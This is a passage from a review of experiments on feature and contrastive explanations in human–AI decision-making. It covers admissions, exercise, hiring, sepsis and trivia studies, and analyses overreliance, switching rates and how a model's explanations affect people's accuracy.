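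Ma and colleagues used a pilot study to set the threshold for a conflict at a difference of 15 percentage points between a feature's contributions to the participant's and the model's estimates. If a GPA lowers the participant's estimate by 5 points and raises the model's by 13, the 18-point difference counts as a conflict. This threshold can miss large disagreements because it is applied to each feature separately. If five features each raised the model's estimate by 10 points more than the participant's, the estimates would end up 50 points apart, but no feature would count as a conflict. A better rule might select the largest differences until they account for most of the gap between the two estimates.

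Participants could also bring up features that the system had not marked as conflicts, and they often did. The median decision involved one conflict, but participants discussed two features.

A language model, GPT-3.5, handles the conversation, while the admissions model and its training data supply the evidence. If a participant objects that a GPA is not that low, the software can look up how it compares with other applicants' grades. But in the pilot study, about a third of people's statements drew on experience or beliefs unrelated to the data. One participant valued the statement of purpose because applicants use it to show who they are in their own words, an argument the software can't directly answer with statistics about past applicants.

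### How the AI updates its opinion

After a discussion, the AI can move its contribution for a feature towards the participant's. The new value is

A′ = [(1 − U)A + S·H] / (1 − U + S)

where A is the AI's current contribution, H is the participant's, U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the participant's argument. Both U and S run from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 determines S by rating the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic, evidence and relevance.

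In the GPA example, A = +13 and H = −5. If U is 0.2 and S is 0.4, the new contribution is (0.8 × 13 − 0.4 × 5) / 1.2 = +7, so the AI's overall estimate falls by 6 points. If the argument were rated 0.8 instead (S = 0.8), the contribution would fall to +4.

Under this rule, an AI that is completely certain moves only halfway to the participant's view even after a perfect argument, while one that is completely uncertain adopts that view entirely after any argument rated above zero. The formula also doesn't penalize repetition, so another argument rated 0.4 would lower the contribution from +7 to +3 even if it only restated the first.

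The update can therefore reduce a disagreement without making the AI's estimate more accurate. A well-written argument based on a false belief about admissions could shift the AI's estimate more than a clumsy but correct one. The underlying model does not change, so the next applicant with the same GPA will receive the model's original assessment. Five of the 48 people who used the system thought that the AI was learning human knowledge from the discussion. Others wondered whether their arguments had persuaded the AI or whether it was simply programmed to give way.

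### Results from four applicants

Ma and colleagues analysed results from 153 people who had themselves been admitted to a graduate programme. Of these, 48 used the sliders and discussion. Another 51 gave their own prediction, saw the model's recommendation with its SHAP values, and then made a final decision. The remaining 54 worked without AI. Each person judged four applicants, whom the researchers had chosen because both people and the model found such cases difficult. The model was right about two of the four.

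| | Sliders and discussion | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.598 | 0.524 |
| Overreliance: wrong suggestions followed | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Underreliance: right suggestions rejected | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

The differences in accuracy, overreliance and time were statistically significant, but the difference in underreliance was not. People who used the sliders and discussion were more accurate on average than those who worked without AI, but not significantly so. The system may therefore have protected people from bad advice more than it helped them use good advice.

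Overreliance may just have been lower because people paid less attention to the AI. After seeing its estimate, the typical participant in the discussion group moved only 8.5% of the way towards it, compared with 54% in the ordinary explanation group. If a participant started at 40% and the AI estimated 60%, the final estimates would be about 42% and 51%. People lose little accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question.

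But general distrust doesn't fully explain the results, because it should also have led people to reject many more of the right suggestions. They accepted 68% of those, almost as many as the 71% in the other group, while following far fewer of the wrong ones. This is a promising sign that they could tell good advice from bad, but their own judgment may have happened to be good on the two applicants for whom the AI was wrong. Comparing their errors on those two applicants with the errors of people who worked without AI would help distinguish these explanations.

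The small number of applicants is a bigger limitation than the number of participants. With about 50 people in each group, we can be fairly confident that similar people would show the same difference on these four applicants. But we can't tell much from two right suggestions and two wrong ones about how people would judge other applications. For example, the model had learned to add 11 points for US applicants and subtract 4 for applicants from Asia, and fifteen people in the discussion group noticed this bias. A mistake caused by something less conspicuous might have been harder to catch.

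The results also depend on the model's accuracy. Suppose people followed right and wrong suggestions at the rates in the table, however accurate the model was. With a model that was right 80% of the time, as this one was on its full test set, people would make the correct decision 65% of the time with discussion and 64% with ordinary explanations. Above about 86%, ordinary explanations would do slightly better, because the extra right suggestions people rejected with discussion would outnumber the extra wrong ones. People would probably trust a more accurate model more, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that an advantage measured with a model that is right half the time could disappear with a better one.

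The study also doesn't establish which part of the system helped. Unlike the ordinary explanation group, the discussion group stated a contribution for every feature, talked with a language model, saw statistics from the training data and watched the AI revise its opinion. They also spent seven times as long on each decision. Any of these differences could have reduced overreliance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing the components separately. It would be useful to add one group that uses the sliders without a discussion and another that has four minutes to think about an ordinary explanation. Both groups in the study made an initial prediction before seeing the AI's, so that step alone can't explain the difference in overreliance.

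This approach may take too long to be practical in some settings. At the median times in the study, 500 applications would take about 33 hours with discussion and less than 5 hours with ordinary explanations. In pilot sessions with eight or ten applicants, people stopped discussing conflicts after three or four and simply moved the sliders. An admissions office would probably have to reserve discussion for a few difficult applications.

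### Comparing prediction with asking

Predicting a person's choice takes none of their time and works for someone the system has never met, but it requires past decisions from similar people. Asking the person requires no such data and reveals how they weighed this particular case. Of the two systems, only the one with sliders produces a full feature contrast, because it compares the person's contributions with the model's. It could show Ben that he and the expert differ over muscle.

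The sliders also let people convey private information, though not very well. Suppose an admissions reader knows that an applicant's grades fell because of an illness that the profile doesn't mention. No slider represents illness, so the reader would have to raise the contribution of GPA and explain why. The AI would then adjust its assessment according to how convincing the explanation sounded, without being able to check it. The system based on predicted choices can't receive such information.

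The two experiments also measured success differently. Buçinca and colleagues found that people made better decisions on their own afterwards, but not while they were using the AI. Ma and colleagues found that people made better decisions with the AI than with ordinary explanations. They also saw a trend towards higher accuracy over the four applicants (p = 0.051), but did not test people without the AI afterwards. The exercise study is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants to train junior physicians, and the admissions study to one that wants fewer mistakes today. Neither study tested physicians or real admissions staff.

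Both studies suggest that asking people to answer first is not enough to prevent overreliance. People who chose an exercise before seeing the recommendation still followed 59% of wrong recommendations. In the admissions study, people who gave a prediction and then saw an ordinary explanation followed 65% of wrong suggestions. The percentages aren't directly comparable because one task offered seven options and the other offered two.

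*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), a more recent experiment, gives only limited support to contrastive explanations. It studied software agents that choose actions using explicitly programmed beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. Asked why, it gives six reasons, including that Ann is not in her office, so her coffee is unavailable. Asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

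Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, trusted the system more and felt they understood it better. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse. The person asking the question supplied the foil, and the study measured people's views of the system rather than how well they learned a task, so it does not replicate the exercise study. Its results do raise the possibility that contrastive explanations help partly because they are shorter. The exercise study leaves the same possibility open, because its contrastive explanations covered only the features on which two exercises differed, while its one-sided explanations covered all the recommended exercise's merits.

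Another way to choose what to show is to test people without explanations first and find out what they fail to use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends this after reanalysing two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether a text was deceptive, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out. According to the reanalysis, a check before the experiment would have predicted that these explanations would not help.

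The exercise study tested 20 people without help, but used their choices only to select the foil. The same data could also show which features people tend to neglect. If most workers already gave flexibility enough weight but ignored whether an exercise was too strenuous, an explanation could emphasise intensity. ILIV-SHAP has a similar aim and highlights features according to how much they could improve a person's decisions.

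### Tips based on costly differences

Explaining all the disagreements may be unnecessary if one simple change would prevent most of the harm they cause. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, look for the single rule that would most improve what a person already does. They give the example of experienced physicians, who have learned to order laboratory tests as early as possible so that patients wait less. This rule is easy to state but hard to discover on the job, because many other things affect how long a patient waits.

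The method first estimates people's strategy from records of their past decisions. It also trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns which actions lead to higher rewards over time. It then considers rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The best rule, ρ*, is

ρ* = arg max J(π_H ⊕ ρ)

where π_H is the person's current strategy and π_H ⊕ ρ is the same strategy with the rule replacing it whenever the condition holds. J is the average total reward, and arg max means choosing the rule that makes J as large as possible. The search doesn't ask whether people will follow the rule, only how well they would do if they did.

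Ranking disagreements by total time lost can give very different advice from ranking them by how common they are. Suppose that in 100 decisions a restaurant manager differs from the network 40 times over who should chop vegetables, losing one second each time, and ten times by giving the chef a job that someone else could do, losing 30 seconds each time. The vegetable disagreements add up to only 40 seconds and the chef disagreements to 300, so a tip about the chef would help much more.

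Calculating the benefit of a real tip is harder because following it changes the situations that come next. If the manager keeps the chef free, different orders will be waiting a minute later, and the records may contain few examples of what people do in that situation. Testing every possible rule in a separate experiment would be too expensive, so Bastani and colleagues approximate the benefit from the existing records.

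The method was tested in a computer game in which online workers managed a virtual kitchen. Players assigned the steps of food orders to three virtual workers with different abilities and tried to finish as quickly as possible. They sometimes did better by leaving a worker idle until a more suitable job appeared. In one version, players managed the same kitchen for three rounds. In another, the chef left after two rounds, so players had to abandon habits that had worked before and learn a new strategy over four more rounds.

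People who received the algorithm's tips did significantly better than those who received no tip or tips chosen by simpler methods. They also improved in ways the tip did not directly describe, which suggests they combined it with their own experience. This is encouraging because a short rule takes seconds to read, whereas discussing an application feature by feature takes minutes. However, tips address a group's usual mistakes, so a physician could not learn from them why the model disagrees about a particular patient.

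The kitchen game also made it easy to judge which differences slowed orders down, because it recorded how long each order took and the network could practise as often as necessary. A hospital can't let a network learn by trying treatments on patients. It would have to estimate how each difference affects patients from past cases, in which physicians may have chosen treatments for reasons nobody recorded. If they gave a drug mainly to patients who looked especially ill, for instance, the drug could seem harmful in the records, which could lead to a tip to avoid it.

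## How people respond to feature explanations when they disagree

Most experiments on feature explanations show people the model's features without comparing them with the person's own. They provide only indirect evidence about feature contrasts, because someone who learns that a model relied on total protein must still work out how that differs from their own reasoning. An older line of psychology experiments is more directly relevant because it showed people how they themselves had weighted the features.

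### Learning one's own weights or learning the task

Psychologists working with the lens model called this method cognitive feedback. After a person judged a set of cases, the experimenter fitted an equation to the judgments and reported some of the results to the person before the next set. The report could include task information (how the features relate to the outcome), cognitive information (how the person's judgments relate to the features), and functional validity information (how closely the judgments follow the outcome).

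In the earlier example about student marks, the person would learn from cognitive information that they treat P and M as equally important, and from task information that M should count about twice as much as P.

In *Effects of cognitive feedback on performance*, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed these experiments and concluded that task information produced most of the improvement. They found little evidence that people became more accurate by learning their own weights. Balzer and other colleagues tested the components separately in 1992 and found much the same result.

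This makes sense because you can know that you weight two marks equally without knowing which one deserves more weight. A feature contrast also shows the model's weights, which can serve as information about the task if the model has learned it well. Most of the benefit may then come from the model's half of the contrast. A hospital could perhaps get much of that benefit by telling physicians which features predict the outcome, without fitting a model to their decisions.

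However, many of these experiments taught people an unfamiliar task with a few numerical features, so the participants had no long-standing policy to correct. An experienced physician might ignore advice to rely more on urea because she believes she already does. Showing her how much weight she actually gives urea could make the advice useful, but this is a guess that these experiments don't test.

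### How people override a model

Chen and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while using a model, which showed how they decided to overrule it. Half judged from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again in a new order with the model's predictions, ten of which were right. For eight cases, they also saw feature weights from LIME. For each of the other eight, they saw two similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

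Participants drew on three kinds of intuition to override the AI. The first was about the outcome. For example, one participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. The second was about features, such as a belief that age should count for more than education. The third was about the limits of AI, including bias and trouble with unusual cases.

People often considered more than the features listed on the screen. Some combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage", and some who read "engineer" imagined a particular type of engineer before judging whether the weight was reasonable. Comparing only the listed features would miss these differences.

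The table adds up the decisions from both tasks.

| First answer, without AI | AI's prediction | Right in the end, with feature weights | Right in the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| All cases | | 130 of 208 | 148 of 208 |

In both columns, 126 of people's first answers were right. With feature weights, 28 answers went from wrong to right and 24 went from right to wrong, a net gain of 4. With similar cases, 36 went from wrong to right and 14 went from right to wrong, a net gain of 22. About the same number of answers changed between right and wrong with each kind of explanation (52 and 50), but a much larger share of the changes were corrections when people saw similar cases.

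Chen and colleagues suggest that the feature weights distracted people from their own first impressions. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less". In the income task, people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases, they admitted having little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation after considering only some of the features. People made the same kind of switch ten times in the biography task, four of them despite disagreeing with the explanation.

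People also sometimes abandoned a correct answer even though the AI had given the same one, mainly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. A feature contrast that lists every difference in weight could encourage this, so it would be safer to leave out differences too small to affect the decision.

The study can't show that feature weights are worse than a bare prediction, because no group saw predictions alone. The comparison between feature weights and similar cases is fairer, since people saw a prediction either way, but the similar cases also came with true answers. Those answers are a form of task information, which feature weights do not provide, so people may have benefited from learning the outcomes rather than from seeing examples instead of features. Nobody judged a case twice without AI, so some of the changes in people's judgments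 may just be inconsistency.

### A second model that disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) gave people reasons on both sides of a disagreement between two models. They asked 178 online participants to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine. The main model made a prediction for each review and was wrong on eight. The second model disagreed with it on every review.

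One group saw only the main model's predictions, and another also saw the words that supported them. A third group saw those words as well as the second model's predictions and the words that supported them. The last group saw the words that counted for and against the main model's predictions, but nothing from the second model.

People who saw the second model's explanation followed significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001) or people who saw both kinds of evidence from one model (p = 0.009). Learning that another model disagrees therefore seems to keep people from following wrong predictions more than a list of counterevidence does. The supporting words alone did not make people follow more wrong predictions than no explanation did, although the researchers had expected them to.

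Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which the researchers take as a good sign. But if accuracy stays exactly the same while people reject more of the wrong predictions, they must also reject more of the right ones. Suppose overreliance fell by 15 percentage points, which is 1.2 of the eight wrong predictions. With the same accuracy, people would also have rejected 1.2 more of the 12 right predictions, or 10 percentage points. They would have relied on the model less without getting better at recognising its mistakes.

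Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the main model is right when the two disagree. In the experiment, it was right 60% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy by 5 points (0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 10 = −5).

### Reasons that crowd out private information

A person's disagreement is especially valuable when they have information the model lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading an AI's reasons. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged 40 job candidates. For each one, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again.

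For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had more weight in the formula that determined the right answers than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations. Others also saw a short or long version of its reasoning, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as ordinary text rather than a list of feature contributions.

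| AI's reasoning | Final decisions that matched the AI's, last 20 candidates | Rise in accuracy from the first 20 candidates to the last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Short | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group gained from the personality rating, but those who saw the AI's reasoning gained less. The gain was about a sixth smaller for people who saw the long version of the reasoning than for those who saw none. The loss in final accuracy may be smaller than this suggests, because people who saw the reasoning were already doing slightly better on the first 20 candidates.

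This result gives reason to doubt that feature contrasts would help, because participants already knew which feature the AI lacked. A contrast that marked personality fit as missing from the model would have told them nothing new. Showing how far the missing feature should move the estimate might help more, but this experiment did not test that.

### How physicians used different cues

Some information changes how physicians think without changing how often they agree with a model. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians training in critical care to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. In three of the cases, each physician saw various combinations of eight types of AI cue, including risk scores, treatment recommendations and what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

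Two of the cues listed a patient's feature values. One showed those the patient shared with the 100 most similar patients in the records, and the other showed those that differed most from theirs. The researchers saw no sign that the shared values influenced anyone, but the unusual ones sometimes made physicians reassess the patient.

For one patient, the unusual features included a history of heart valve disease, which would normally be a reason to give less fluid. Four of the five physicians who saw these features looked for further evidence, decided that the disease had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who had no AI information for this patient gave more than a litre. The cue suggested caution but led to a bolder decision, so counting how often physicians followed it would have missed its influence. The study did not measure whether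 the bolder decision was better for the patient.

These results are mildly encouraging for feature contrasts, which also leave out unremarkable features. But the cue compared the patient with other patients, not the physician with a model, as a contrast would. Physicians wanted to see unusual features only after forming their own impression, or when a patient was not improving as expected.

The treatments mentioned on the screen can also affect which ones physicians consider. For another patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid from the body, considered giving them, compared with one of the six without AI information. A contrast that names an alternative treatment could therefore change decisions just by mentioning it.

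### Scores that barely moved admissions officers

Experts working in an institution may respond much less than participants in an experiment. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Two similarly accurate models, trained on slightly different past data, gave each applicant a score from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw.

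The scores differed for 14,305 applicants, by an average of about two points. Among these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.1, so there may have been no effect at all. Results for particular gaps between the scores pointed in both directions. (For one of those gaps, the paper prints a decrease of 3.7 points, though the admission rates beside it show an increase from 1.6% to 5.3%.)

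Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect of one percentage point would still matter. The interval therefore runs from a slight decrease in an applicant's chances to an increase of about a quarter.

Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but paid little attention to small differences. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a guide to which files needed attention, not as a recommendation. Because the officers saw no features and no explanation of the score, the experiment can't show how they would respond to a feature contrast. It is still a reason not to assume that a large effect among online participants will appear in an admissions office.

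### What makes people adopt an explanation

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examined which explanations people adopted in a trivia tournament and which ones came with a right answer. The 23 experienced players worked in teams, each with two AI teammates. On the questions studied, a team agreed on its own answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

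The researchers measured 57 properties of each explanation, such as its length and whether it quoted the question. They then tested how well each property alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. How well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, and how coherent its reasoning was, 72%. The team's choice depended more on surface properties. Quotations predicted it 70% of the time, and similarity in meaning to the question, 66%. Only one property, whether the explanation tied its answer to specific evidence in the question, was among the six best predictors of both.

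The 76% figure is less impressive than it looks, because always assuming that the AI was right would have been correct about 59% of the time. A language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and if it had access to the answers, its ratings may partly reflect whether the AI was right. The researchers did not vary the explanations at random, so something other than quotations may have persuaded the teams.

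Explanations seem to have played a small part in the teams' decisions. When teams revised an answer, they followed agreement between the AIs 54.8% of the time and an explanation only 4.4% of the time. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. Comparing the evidence behind the matching answers might have shown whether those answers were independent.

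### Whether the content of an explanation matters

People can make better decisions after seeing an explanation even if they don't use its content. For the deception experiment mentioned earlier, in which people judged hotel reviews, *Explanations are a Means to an End* reports how much more accurate those who saw an explanation were than those who saw none.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
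|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Words highlighted at random | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The random highlights carried no information about what the model had relied on, yet people who saw them gained about 70% as much as those who saw the real ones. The intervals overlap, so it may have made no difference which words were highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. Or it may have made the model's advice look better supported, so that people followed it more often, which was usually the right decision.

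The reanalysis also gives a theoretical reason to expect the content of explanations to help little. An explanation is calculated from the case's features and the model's prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who had both, and knew how they relate to the outcome, would learn nothing from it. An explanation can still help real people use that information, but in the experiment on positive and negative reviews, the effect of explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

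Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people an AI's prediction first and its explanation second, so that they could measure the effect of each. When 27 people solved visual puzzles, seeing the prediction raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. After the explanation was added, their accuracy was almost unchanged at 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

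Explanations did much better in a separate experiment with ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI answered six of the ten correctly. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people who also saw explanations written by a language model. The explanations helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who saw them accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the answers.

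A written argument about a logic question can include steps the reader can check, whereas a feature weight doesn't show why the feature should matter. This may explain the difference, but each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's errors, so one is probably a mistake.

These mixed results fit the wider evidence. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone did better than the person alone.

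That average combines many tasks and kinds of explanation, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in particular settings such as the LSAT questions. It also provides little evidence about feature contrasts, which few experiments besides the deliberation study have tested.

### Changing one's mind correctly

An explanation that changes many people's minds may do little for their accuracy, as the feature weights in the think-aloud study did. For a decision with two options, and ignoring cases in which the person and the model agree at first, the change in accuracy is

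change = p₁s₁ − p₂s₂

Here p₁ is the share of cases in which the person is wrong at first and the advice is right, and p₂ is the share in which the person is right at first and the advice is wrong. The rates s₁ and s₂ are how often the person then switches in the first and second kind of case, respectively.

Suppose a physician is right in 70% of cases, a model is right in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Then p₁, the share of cases where only the model is right, is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and p₂, the share where only the physician is right, is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The switching rates below are invented.

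| What the physician sees | Switches to right advice (s₁) | Switches to wrong advice (s₂) | All decisions changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 50% | 50% | 19% | +5.0 points |
| Persuasive explanation | 60% | 80% | 26% | +3.2 points |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 40% | 10% | 11% | +8.2 points |

The persuasive explanation improves accuracy the least, but a study that reported only how often people agreed with the model would rank it first because it changes the most decisions. Reporting only overreliance (s₂) would also be misleading, because an explanation that made people ignore the model altogether would reduce overreliance to zero but also remove any benefit.

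Experimenters therefore need to record people's first answers and report the two switching rates separately. They should also have some people judge the same cases twice without advice, to see how many answers change through inconsistency alone. The advice should be about as accurate as it would be in practice, because its accuracy determines p₁ and p₂.

Switching to a model's correct answer doesn't show that someone has learned from it. A physician may accept the model's answer about one patient and treat the next one as before. To find out, experimenters have to test people on new cases without the model, preferably weeks later, and compare their answers with real outcomes. Fitting the physician's weights again would show whether they had moved towards the features that predict the outcome, or only towards the model's mistakes. Cognitive-feedback experiments routinely measured later judgments,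 and the exercise study tested people without help immediately after practice. None of the other AI experiments described in this section tested people without help afterwards.

To test a feature contrast properly, researchers would need to compare it with other displays. One group could see only the prediction, a second the model's features, a third the full contrast with their own weights, and a fourth a contrast with someone else's weights. If the fourth group improved as much as the third, using each person's own weights would have added nothing.
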